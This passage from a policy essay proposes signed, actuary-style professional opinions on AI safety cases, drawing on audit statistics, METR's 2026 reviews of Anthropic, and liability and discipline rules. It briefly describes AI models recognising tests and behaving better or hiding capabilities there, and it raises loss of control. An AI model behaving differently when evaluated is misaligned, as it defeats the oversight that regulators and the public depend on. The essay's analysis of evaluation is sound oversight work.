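The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 tasks were 30 tasks, each in a hundred slightly different wordings, they might be worth little more than 30 trials, and the limit would be nearly 10 per cent. Efficient testing does not solve this problem, because it estimates an average score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of their benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent, but ten trials without a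 failure would leave a limit of 26 per cent on the failure rate.

#### When the system behaves differently under test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. AI models can sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave better or hide what they can do. Anthropic lists an understanding of such problems among the skills an outside evaluator needs.

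Suppose that the agent recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 trials then provide information about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1. That allows up to 100,000 failures over 10 million tasks. If the agent recognised every test, even 3 million clean trials would provide no information about how it behaves with customers. The signer usually doesn't know what proportion of tests the agent recognises, so can't simply correct the calculation.

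The method that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested can also detect deliberate underperformance, but only the naive kind. For the office agent, reviewing 3,000 real tasks from a small early release, with customers' consent, would be more reliable. If none contained a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would again be about 0.1 per cent, without the doubt about whether the agent behaves differently in tests. This approach works for failures that are frequent and not too harmful, but not for finding out whether a system would help start an epidemic.

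### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the nearest existing example of an outside opinion on a question like this. METR published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges Anthropic's August conclusions about the risks of using AI to do AI research.

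The METR team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models without charge, and it could decline individual requests for information. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own records of their performance.

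Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

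METR used its overall judgement to give a wider range than the confidence interval. An opinion that gave only the interval would have made the estimate look more certain than it was. An actuary's range of reasonable estimates serves a similar purpose, since most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of method.

#### Where METR and the company differed

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR saw, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

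An outside signer can be useful in such a case even when the company has not lied. Both phrases fit a figure of 1.97, but readers of the public version would have assumed a wider margin below the cut-off of 2. METR's own assessment measured a related quantity, the overall rate of improvement, and 2 was well within the range METR considered possible, so it could hardly have given a clean opinion that the company was below such a cut-off.

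METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A signer could word this as an opinion that supports the conclusion about risk and qualifies the statement about the threshold. If METR could have given only one overall verdict, it would have had to drop one of these findings.

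In a May review, METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report on the same risk, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR's finding is close to an adverse opinion on a safety case, but it did not mean that the risk was high, because a company can reach a correct conclusion from weak evidence.

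#### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

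Signed opinions could usefully adopt a practice from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report. METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence affected its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions they could check and which they have to accept on trust.

The assessment also contains two disclosures that an actuary would recognise. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other research, before METR had reached a conclusion. In a formal opinion, this would be a limit on scope, and the signer would give no opinion on that subject. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

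Anthropic chose to allow this examination and could have published nothing. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. Both documents name METR as their author, so no individual is accountable for them as a signer would be.

### Would two signers agree?

If two qualified signers often reached different conclusions from the same evidence, a developer's result would depend partly on which signer reviewed its system. No studies seem to have directly examined whether experts agree on safety cases. The nearest evidence is about their agreement on proposals for safety research.

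In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their preferences. Even for these pairs, the team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

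If two signers each matched the recorded answer 77 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other about 65 per cent of the time. A regulator that commissioned a second opinion on six or seven cases a year, as suggested earlier, would see a disagreement in about two of them. Disagreement could be less common for safety cases, because a signer decides whether evidence supports a stated claim rather than which of two research ideas is better. It could also be more common, because Baig and colleagues removed the pairs on which researchers felt unsure.

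Experts don't agree much more about research proposals in general. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts score 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas with an average correlation of 0.57. They agreed least on soundness, the quality most like the one a signer has to judge.

Narrower claims should make signers more likely to agree. Two signers who look at 3,000 trials without a failure will calculate the same upper limit on the failure rate, even if they disagree about whether the tasks were realistic. Discussion could also help, since Baig and colleagues found it important for reaching high agreement. But two people can talk each other into the same mistake, so each signer should write down a conclusion before the discussion.

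### What takes the place of past claims

An actuary estimates future claims largely from past ones. For AI, the nearest equivalent to past claims depends on the type of risk. The first four rows below use the categories that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, and the last covers catastrophes separately.

| Risk | The nearest equivalent of past claims | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour, such as exceeding permissions | Logs, complaints and incident reports from ordinary use | Failures that nobody noticed, and experience with the newest version |
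| Misuse, such as help with a cyberattack | Attempts by testers and real users to get round the safeguards | Attackers who succeeded and kept quiet |
| Theft of a model or of users' data | Test break-ins and known attacks | Thefts that nobody detected |
| Social harms, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm | Complaints and health studies | Years of follow-up, and a fair comparison with people who don't use AI |
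| A catastrophe caused by misuse or loss of control | Tests and near misses only | Any record of the event itself |

The office agent's developer could soon have more data than most insurers have. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 failures, enough for a signer to see which kinds of task it tends to fail. But the data describe only version 4.2. A signer who uses them for version 5 assumes that past patterns will continue, as an actuary does with the chain ladder, but has less reason to assume it.

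METR faced a related difficulty when it compared Anthropic's recent and earlier progress. If the earlier period was unusually slow, the recent acceleration looks larger than it is.

Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models do so well that the tests no longer distinguish between levels of ability. If a model fails a test of dangerous abilities, that is good evidence that it lacks them. Once it passes, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps that the safeguards will hold, and the old test results do little to support it.

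Test results and near misses can show that the danger of a catastrophe is real and rule out some ways for it to happen, but they cannot give a signer an annual probability the way claims data can. A signer reviewing the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched could give an opinion on whether the model failed particular tests, but would have no sound basis for certifying a risk of one in ten million a year.

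### When an opinion lapses

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals, and would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would run continuously to detect changes in how the system operates.

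For the office agent, the opinion might last six months at most. It would lapse earlier if the developer changed the model, gave it new tools or loosened the permission controls, or if experience contradicted the opinion. For example, if customers confirmed 80 failures in the first 50,000 tasks, the rate would be 0.16 per cent, well above the claimed limit. The true rate might be higher still, because customers won't notice every failure.

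If every small update ended the opinion, a developer that updated its system weekly would need a new one each time. The opinion could instead list changes that leave it in force, such as a new screen design or a translation of the menus. For changes that fall between these and the ones that end the opinion, the developer could rerun the 3,000 tasks and send the signer the results. The signer, not the developer, should decide whether the opinion still stands.

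### Specimen opinions

The four opinions below are illustrations, and no regulator or professional body has adopted their wording. Each concerns the invented office agent but is based on different evidence.

The first opinion is unqualified. The signer ran 3,000 tasks, reviewed 3,000 more from a limited release, and found no failures.

> I have examined the safety case of 4 January 2027 for version 4.2 of the agent. In my opinion, the evidence supports the claim that the agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 office tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. Over 10 million tasks, this could mean nearly 10,000 failures. I relied on the developer's description of how it trained the model, and did not check that description. I give no opinion on deliberate attacks or on catastrophic risks. This opinion expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools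 or its permission controls.

The sentence about 10,000 failures serves a similar purpose to the actuary's warning that claims could exceed the reserve by a material amount. Customers can then decide whether a failure rate that meets the claim is low enough for them.

If the developer had too little evidence about one kind of task, the signer could give a qualified opinion.

> In my opinion, the evidence supports the developer's claim, except for tasks that involve payments. The developer provided only 40 trials of such tasks. None failed, but the true failure rate could still be about 7 per cent. I give no opinion on whether the agent respects its permissions when it makes payments.

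An adverse opinion would be right if the developer had claimed a rate below one in a million based on the same 3,000 trials.

> In my opinion, the evidence supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000, but not the developer's claim of a rate below one in a million. I have not found that the agent is unsafe.

A signer who finds that the evidence does not support the developer's claim states the figure that it would support, as an actuary does when a reserve is deficient. The developer can then correct the claim or do more testing.

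Finally, the signer may be unable to reach a conclusion, and give no opinion.

> I cannot give an opinion on the developer's claim. The agent behaved more cautiously when a task looked like a test, and the developer did not let me see records of real use. I therefore cannot estimate how often the agent exceeds its permissions when working for customers. To reach a conclusion, I would need to review at least 3,000 real tasks.

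These cover four of the actuary's five kinds of opinion. The fifth, for reserves that are too high, has no obvious counterpart in AI safety, because a regulator would rarely object to a system being safer than its developer claimed.

### Is the science too young?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The argument concerns loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to do this, and companies may have trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on existing tests. Developers' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other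 scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators.

The criticism is hard to answer for loss of control, because a signer who certified a low risk would be giving a personal judgement that looked like the result of an established method. The criticism is much weaker against the claim about the office agent, which rests on ordinary statistics and a definition of failure that two people can apply in the same way. The science is mature enough to support some opinions but not others, and a single signature on a whole safety case would hide that difference.

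One reply is that a signer who lacks a sound basis can decline to give an opinion, and that this would be informative. If a competent person studies the evidence for six weeks and still can't reach a conclusion, the developer has not overcome the presumption that its system is unsafe. The board or regulator should know this before approving a release, and they would not learn it from a press release about successful safety tests.

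The reply works only if signers are willing to use that option. Actuaries have the same option, but they almost always called the reserves reasonable at the insurers that failed between 2005 and 2009. A developer that expected a signer to give no opinion on catastrophic risk would have a reason to ask for limited assurance instead, and could then publish a statement that nothing alarming had come to the signer's attention. A regulator could prevent this by forbidding such statements, called negative assurance, on catastrophic risks.

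If signers gave no developer an opinion on loss of control, readers could not tell the careful companies from the careless ones, and might start to ignore the result, just as they might ignore an opinion that is almost always clean. The signer's reasons would then matter more than the result, because one developer might have refused access to its records while another provided everything and still faced a question that nobody knows how to answer. The signer should have to explain why they gave no opinion and what further evidence would help.

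A company can publish evidence alongside a signed opinion, but some evidence has to stay secret. A signature is most useful in those cases, because readers have nothing else to go on, but it could also make it easier for the company to withhold more. The METR assessment left the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. An insurance commissioner can read an actuary's confidential report without a subpoena. Giving an AI regulator a similar right would keep trade secrets from competitors while giving at least one reader outside the company a chance to find the signer's mistakes.

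## Holding the signer to account

A regulator that reads the full report behind an opinion may find that the signer skipped a test or accepted a bad argument. The signer could then face professional discipline, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Supporters of personal signatures hope this risk makes people more careful before they sign, and researchers have tested that idea on accountants.

### Does a named signature improve the work?

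British accounting firms used to sign company audits in the firm's name alone. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, the partner in charge has had to sign personally. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change, and with those of matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

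Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so the researchers looked for signs of it. One sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates instead of cash, and they are abnormal when they are larger than its business would explain. Abnormal accruals fell in the first year of the signature requirement. Companies also met an earnings threshold less often, and meeting one can be a sign of manipulated profits. Auditors gave more qualified reports, and audit fees rose. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that analysts had better information about British companies afterwards.

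The American rule is weaker. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) suggested that audit partners sign reports in their own names. Accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. The PCAOB settled for having firms name the partner in a form on its website. Firms have had to do this since 31 January 2017, within 35 days of the audit report's first filing, but the partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

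Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality and higher fees in the rule's first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, suspected that some of this would have happened without the rule. They used two main comparison groups: companies that had already named the partner at shareholders' meetings, and companies whose auditors reported shortly before the rule began. Against these groups, eight of nine quality measures showed no clear effect, but companies did record bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose about 4 per cent more than in the first group, but not clearly more than in the second.

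The American study could have missed a small effect, but its margin of error for abnormal accruals rules out an improvement even half as large as the British one. The results may differ because signing a report affects a partner more than appearing in a database some weeks later. American partners also already faced PCAOB discipline and a greater risk of lawsuits, so the new rule had less to add. A disagreement between rival researchers doesn't explain the difference, since Chan Li worked on both studies.

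Evidence from the Netherlands complicates the first explanation. Dutch partners also had to start signing personally, but *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality.

Illinois will require lead AI auditors to sign by name, as British audit partners do. AI auditors face little of the oversight that American accountants already had, so a signature could make more difference in AI than it did in American accounting. But accountants who feel more responsible can apply known methods more thoroughly, whereas an AI signer may have no good method to apply.

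Naming signers can also affect which work they take. Deng, Kim and Ye (2019), in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, argue from a theoretical model that disclosing audit partners' names may distort how partners are matched with clients. A professional with a good record of signing AI safety opinions might similarly avoid the riskiest developers, which is another reason to let an administrator assign the cases.

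### How the profession disciplines actuaries

American actuaries divide discipline among several bodies. The Actuarial Standards Board sets the standards of practice, and a joint committee drafts the code of conduct. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and holds hearings, but it can only recommend a penalty. The five actuarial societies decide whether to reprimand, suspend or expel their own members.

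The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026) gives results for every year since 1992. The table shows the last five years.

| Year | Complaints closed | Dismissed, with or without guidance | Actuary counselled | Discipline recommended | Requests for guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 63 | 56 | 4 | 3 | 116 |
| 2022 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
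| 2023 | 16 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 119 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| 2025 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 114 |

In 34 years the board has closed 716 complaints, recommending public discipline in 54 cases and a private reprimand in seven. The complaints cover every kind of actuarial work. Of the 24 open in 2025, 11 concerned pensions and only five concerned property and casualty insurance.

Insurers added $47 billion to the estimated cost of older claims between 2002 and 2004. The board recommended discipline once in those three years and four times in the next three. These figures show that an actuary whose reserves turned out too low faced little risk of discipline from the profession, though they don't by themselves show that the board was lenient.

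One reason may be that the board depends heavily on complaints. The CRUSAP Task Force reported a "widespread perception" that the board received too few because clients and others were reluctant to file them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *2.7 Million Katrina Verdict Against State Farm Ins* (2007). The number also varies a lot. The board's *Annual Summary of Activities 2023* (2024) lists 14 new complaints, and its *Annual Summary of Activities 2024* (2025) lists only six. The number then rose to 19 in 2025.

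AI signers would learn very little from a system like this. The American Academy of Actuaries had about 15,000 members in 2003, so the board's recommendations for public discipline amount to roughly one actuary in 10,000 each year. At that rate, a profession of 40 AI signers would average less than one such case every two centuries.

Actuaries use the board much more for advice. Some of the 114 who asked for guidance in 2025 described managers who had changed their assumptions or pressed them to sign defective filings. One question was about an actuary who signed an opinion but wasn't responsible for most of the work behind it. An AI signer who relies on eight specialists could easily have the same question, and a confidential adviser would cost little to provide.

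If an actuary's confidential report is unacceptable, the NAIC's model law lets state insurance regulators hire another actuary at the insurer's expense. Regulators can also refer the signing actuary to the disciplinary board. But they cannot expel anyone from a professional society, and there is no general actuarial licence for them to revoke.

In Britain, an outside body, the Financial Reporting Council, does more of this work. It sets technical standards for actuaries and can investigate cases that raise a question of public interest. An independent tribunal can then fine the actuary or exclude them from the profession. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries handles ordinary complaints itself. This division looks safer for frontier AI, because a few dozen signers would nearly all know one another and might hesitate to punish a colleague.

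### Lawsuits against actuaries

Lawsuits can cost a signer far more than professional discipline. Pennsylvania's insurance department took control of Reliance Insurance in May 2001 and began liquidating it that October. A year later, the department sued Reliance's outside auditor, Deloitte & Touche, and its appointed actuary, Lommele. The claims included professional negligence and breach of fiduciary duty.

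Deloitte settled in 2008 for $40 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Auditor to Pay $40 Million Settlement in Case of Failed Reliance Insurance* (2008). Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *Deloitte Pays 40 Million to PA for Malpractice* (2008) cites earlier news accounts saying that the firm approved Reliance's reserves in 2000 and soon afterwards told an investment partnership that they were $350 million short. Deloitte admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement also covered the firm's auditing, so it doesn't show what a bad reserve opinion would have cost by itself. The department recovered about $105 million more from Reliance's parent companies and its former directors and officers.

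Courts seem more willing to punish a clear mistake than a poor forecast. In 2011 Maryland's highest court held the actuarial firm Milliman liable for about $73 million. PLANSPONSOR's *Maryland Court of Appeals Holds Actuaries Liable* (2011) reports that the firm had left benefits for surviving spouses out of its pension calculations for 22 years. A year earlier, a federal judge in Ohio had cleared Milliman over flawed reports for another pension fund. The fund had supplied defective data, and there was no evidence that Milliman had fallen below professional standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Milliman Wins Summary Judgment on Claims It Was Negligent* (2010).

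An Arizona court appeared to hold an actuarial firm and two individuals significantly responsible for the failure of AMS Life Insurance. In a brief on appeal, the American Academy of Actuaries (2003) argued that managers set the reserves, that an opinion does not guarantee solvency and that actuaries do not audit the data they receive. It also objected that the court had judged the actuaries' treatment of reinsurance by a standard that the profession adopted only later. Practice at the time, the Academy said, had ranged from "perfunctory to detailed cash flow analysis".

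The Academy was defending its members, but its last point would matter a great deal in AI. If no accepted standard existed when a signer approved a safety case, a court would have to decide what a careful signer would have done. Careful signers would have no standard to cite in their defence, and a careless signer could argue that nobody had agreed on anything better.

The court would also need to know what evidence the signer had when signing. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late without records made as events happen. A signer should therefore have to keep a dated file of the tests, the developer's answers and the reasons for accepting them.

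### What an AI signer could owe

Suppose a signer earns $2 million for an opinion and has a 1 per cent chance of being liable for a $1 billion loss. The expected cost is $10 million, five times the fee. A sensible signer would refuse the work, demand a cap on liability, or hedge the opinion until it covered almost nothing.

Higher fees would be an expensive solution. If a developer or a levy had to cover $10 million of expected liability for each of 32 opinions a year, the cost would be $320 million, compared with about $17.3 million for the work itself by the earlier estimate.

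The price that signers ask for accepting liability is also evidence of how much they trust their own estimates. If a signer believed that the chance of catastrophe was one in ten million a year, the expected cost of a $1 billion liability would be only $100 a year. A signer who certifies that probability but wants millions of dollars to accept the liability must either doubt the estimate or expect courts to blame the wrong people.

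Few individuals could pay anything close to $1 billion. Someone with $3 million can lose only $3 million, whatever the court awards, so unlimited personal liability would deter careful people from signing and still leave victims with almost nothing. If the aim is compensation, a firm or an insurer has to cover the damages the signer can't pay.

#### Caps and insurance

A cap on liability makes the work affordable, but if it is too low, the signer has little financial reason to be careful. Suppose another $300,000 of testing would cut the chance of liability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

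| Limit on the signer's liability | Expected cost without the extra tests | Expected saving from the extra tests | Left for others to bear after a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10 million | $5 million | Nothing, if the signer can pay |
| $100 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $900 million |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | $980 million |

With a liability cap of $20 million, the signer saves money by skipping the tests. The tests pay for themselves only if the cap is at least $60 million. At $100 million, the signer would spend $300,000 on the tests, face $500,000 in expected liability, and have $1.2 million of the fee left for the rest of the work, which should cost about $540,000. Real signers won't know these probabilities, but a regulator choosing a cap faces the same trade-off.

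Insurance could cover liability up to the cap, but it weakens the incentive to be careful unless the signer has to pay the first part of any claim. An insurer might inspect a signer's methods before offering cover, but it would have hardly any past claims to base its price on. Cover may also be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and they want governments to settle those requests quickly. Insurance cannot restore a lost licence, so the threat of losing it would still matter to a fully insured signer.

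Private contracts can create a further obstacle. After Louisiana's insurance department took over a failed health insurer, the insurer's receiver sued several parties, including Milliman, which had set the insurer's first premiums. The receiver's law firm puts the insurer's losses at more than $50 million in its first 18 months of selling policies (The Cullens Group, 2020). The receiver and Milliman then fought over whether a clause in Milliman's contract sent the claim to private arbitration. A law on AI signers should stop signers and developers from using contracts to lower the cap or move disputes out of public view.

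#### Safe harbours and the liability gap

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want one for safety research and auditing done in good faith, as long as auditors follow established best practices and the protection doesn't create a "liability gap".

Legal protections for developers and signers could easily leave victims uncompensated. Suppose the law shields from liability both a developer that obtains a clean opinion and a signer who followed accepted practice. If the system then causes $1 billion in damage, the victims get nothing, even though both the developer and the signer may have made mistakes. If the signer's liability is instead capped at $20 million, the victims are still $980 million short.

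The simplest solution is to let a signature limit the signer's liability but never the developer's. The developer should remain liable for whatever the signer doesn't pay, because it controls the system and earns most of the money from it. Developers would object that they get less in return for an audit, and fewer might volunteer for one, but this no longer matters much once the law requires the opinion.

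The signer's own protection should cover only honest mistakes. Someone who hid a failed test, or signed without reading the evidence, should lose both the cap and the safe harbour.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to supervise AI auditors. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, because the profession's self-regulation had failed. Without waiting for a complaint, the board inspects every year the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects the others at least once every three years. It can fine accountants or bar them from auditing public companies.

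For AI, the equivalent body could:

- read the signer's file and check that the evidence supports the opinion
- rerun some of the tests
- commission a complete second opinion in some cases
- order more training or supervision, suspend the licence, or withdraw it

The last of these should apply to individuals as well as firms, to avoid the gap in California's register.

If the body had a second signer redo one opinion in five, a signer who gave three opinions a year would have about a 49 per cent chance of having at least one redone within a year, and 74 per cent within two. That is a much stronger reason for care than a complaint that may never come. But inspectors should judge whether the signer's reasoning was competent on the evidence available, not whether the second signer agreed, because signers who could lose their licences over honest disagreements would soon learn to copy one another.

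Signers must not know in advance which opinions the body will check. According to *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023), the Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm KPMG with using confidential information about the PCAOB's planned inspections. KPMG didn't name the partners involved, so investors could not tell whether a partner had left an audit because of the scandal or through normal rotation. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by waiting until opinions are signed to pick at random which ones to check, and by publishing the names of the people it disciplines.

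The PCAOB's record is mixed. Its staff reported that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support the opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these figures are high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. But without inspections, few people outside the firms would have known about the failures.

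Some critics think the PCAOB is unnecessary. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. For AI, speed is a more serious worry. The board took eight years to make its rule on naming partners, and an AI regulator that slow would be writing rules for systems no longer in use.

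It would also struggle to find inspectors because the field is so small, and those it found would often be former colleagues of the signers. Short terms of service and a ban on inspecting recent employers would help limit these conflicts of interest, but both would further shrink the pool of inspectors.

### Refusing to sign and reporting a developer

A signer who refuses to approve a release may lose a client, and one who reports a developer may lose access to its future models. The earlier proposals on fees, dismissal and a legal right of access would reduce both risks.

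California's frontier AI law already protects certain developer employees who report catastrophic risks, and the state's law on AI auditors protects the auditors' own staff. An outside signer also needs protection from the developer, including against lawsuits for breach of confidence and against exclusion from later work.

A single insider can do a lot to hold a company to account. In 2016 a former actuary at the American health insurer Humana sued it, alleging that it had told the government it would pay 75 per cent of members' drug costs under one plan while estimating internally that it might pay as little as 64.5 per cent. Humana defended its assumptions but agreed in 2024 to settle for $90 million, and a court later ordered it to pay another $32.2 million in fees, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Court orders Humana to pay $32M in fees following False Claims settlement*. The Justice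 Department had declined to join the case, so it would probably not have been pursued without the actuary.

That suit relied on the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare Innovation's *Court Orders Humana to Pay $90M in Groundbreaking Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Case* reports that whistleblower suits brought in more than $2.3 billion of the $2.68 billion recovered under the Act in fiscal year 2023. These suits have faced a constitutional challenge. An AI signer could use the Act if a developer lied to win a government contract, but not if the developer merely endangered the public.

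A right to report may not be enough, since people with much to lose can choose not to use it. Actuaries have a duty to report apparent, unresolved and material violations of their code. Their disciplinary board received 114 requests for guidance in 2025, and 31 of them raised this duty. Some actuaries asked how to complain when the facts were confidential, or whether they could stay anonymous. None of the 24 complaints open that year accused an actuary of failing to report, so the board seems to advise on the duty more than it enforces it.

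For AI, the rules should list the events that trigger the duty to report. A signer might have to tell the regulator if the developer falsified evidence, released a system while misrepresenting the opinion, or ignored a danger that could cause serious harm before the next review. The signer would normally tell the board first and give it five business days to respond, as an actuary does after finding an error. If people are in immediate danger, the signer should go straight to the regulator. A confidentiality agreement should not override the duty, and a signer who reports in good faith should not be liable for being wrong.

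Developers' engineers may say less to a signer who has to report them. This matters because signers learn a lot from candid conversations about things that nearly went wrong. Keeping the duty to report narrow limits the problem. For example, a signer who hears that a test was badly designed would just ask for a better one, but would tell the regulator if an engineer admitted that managers had deleted the results.
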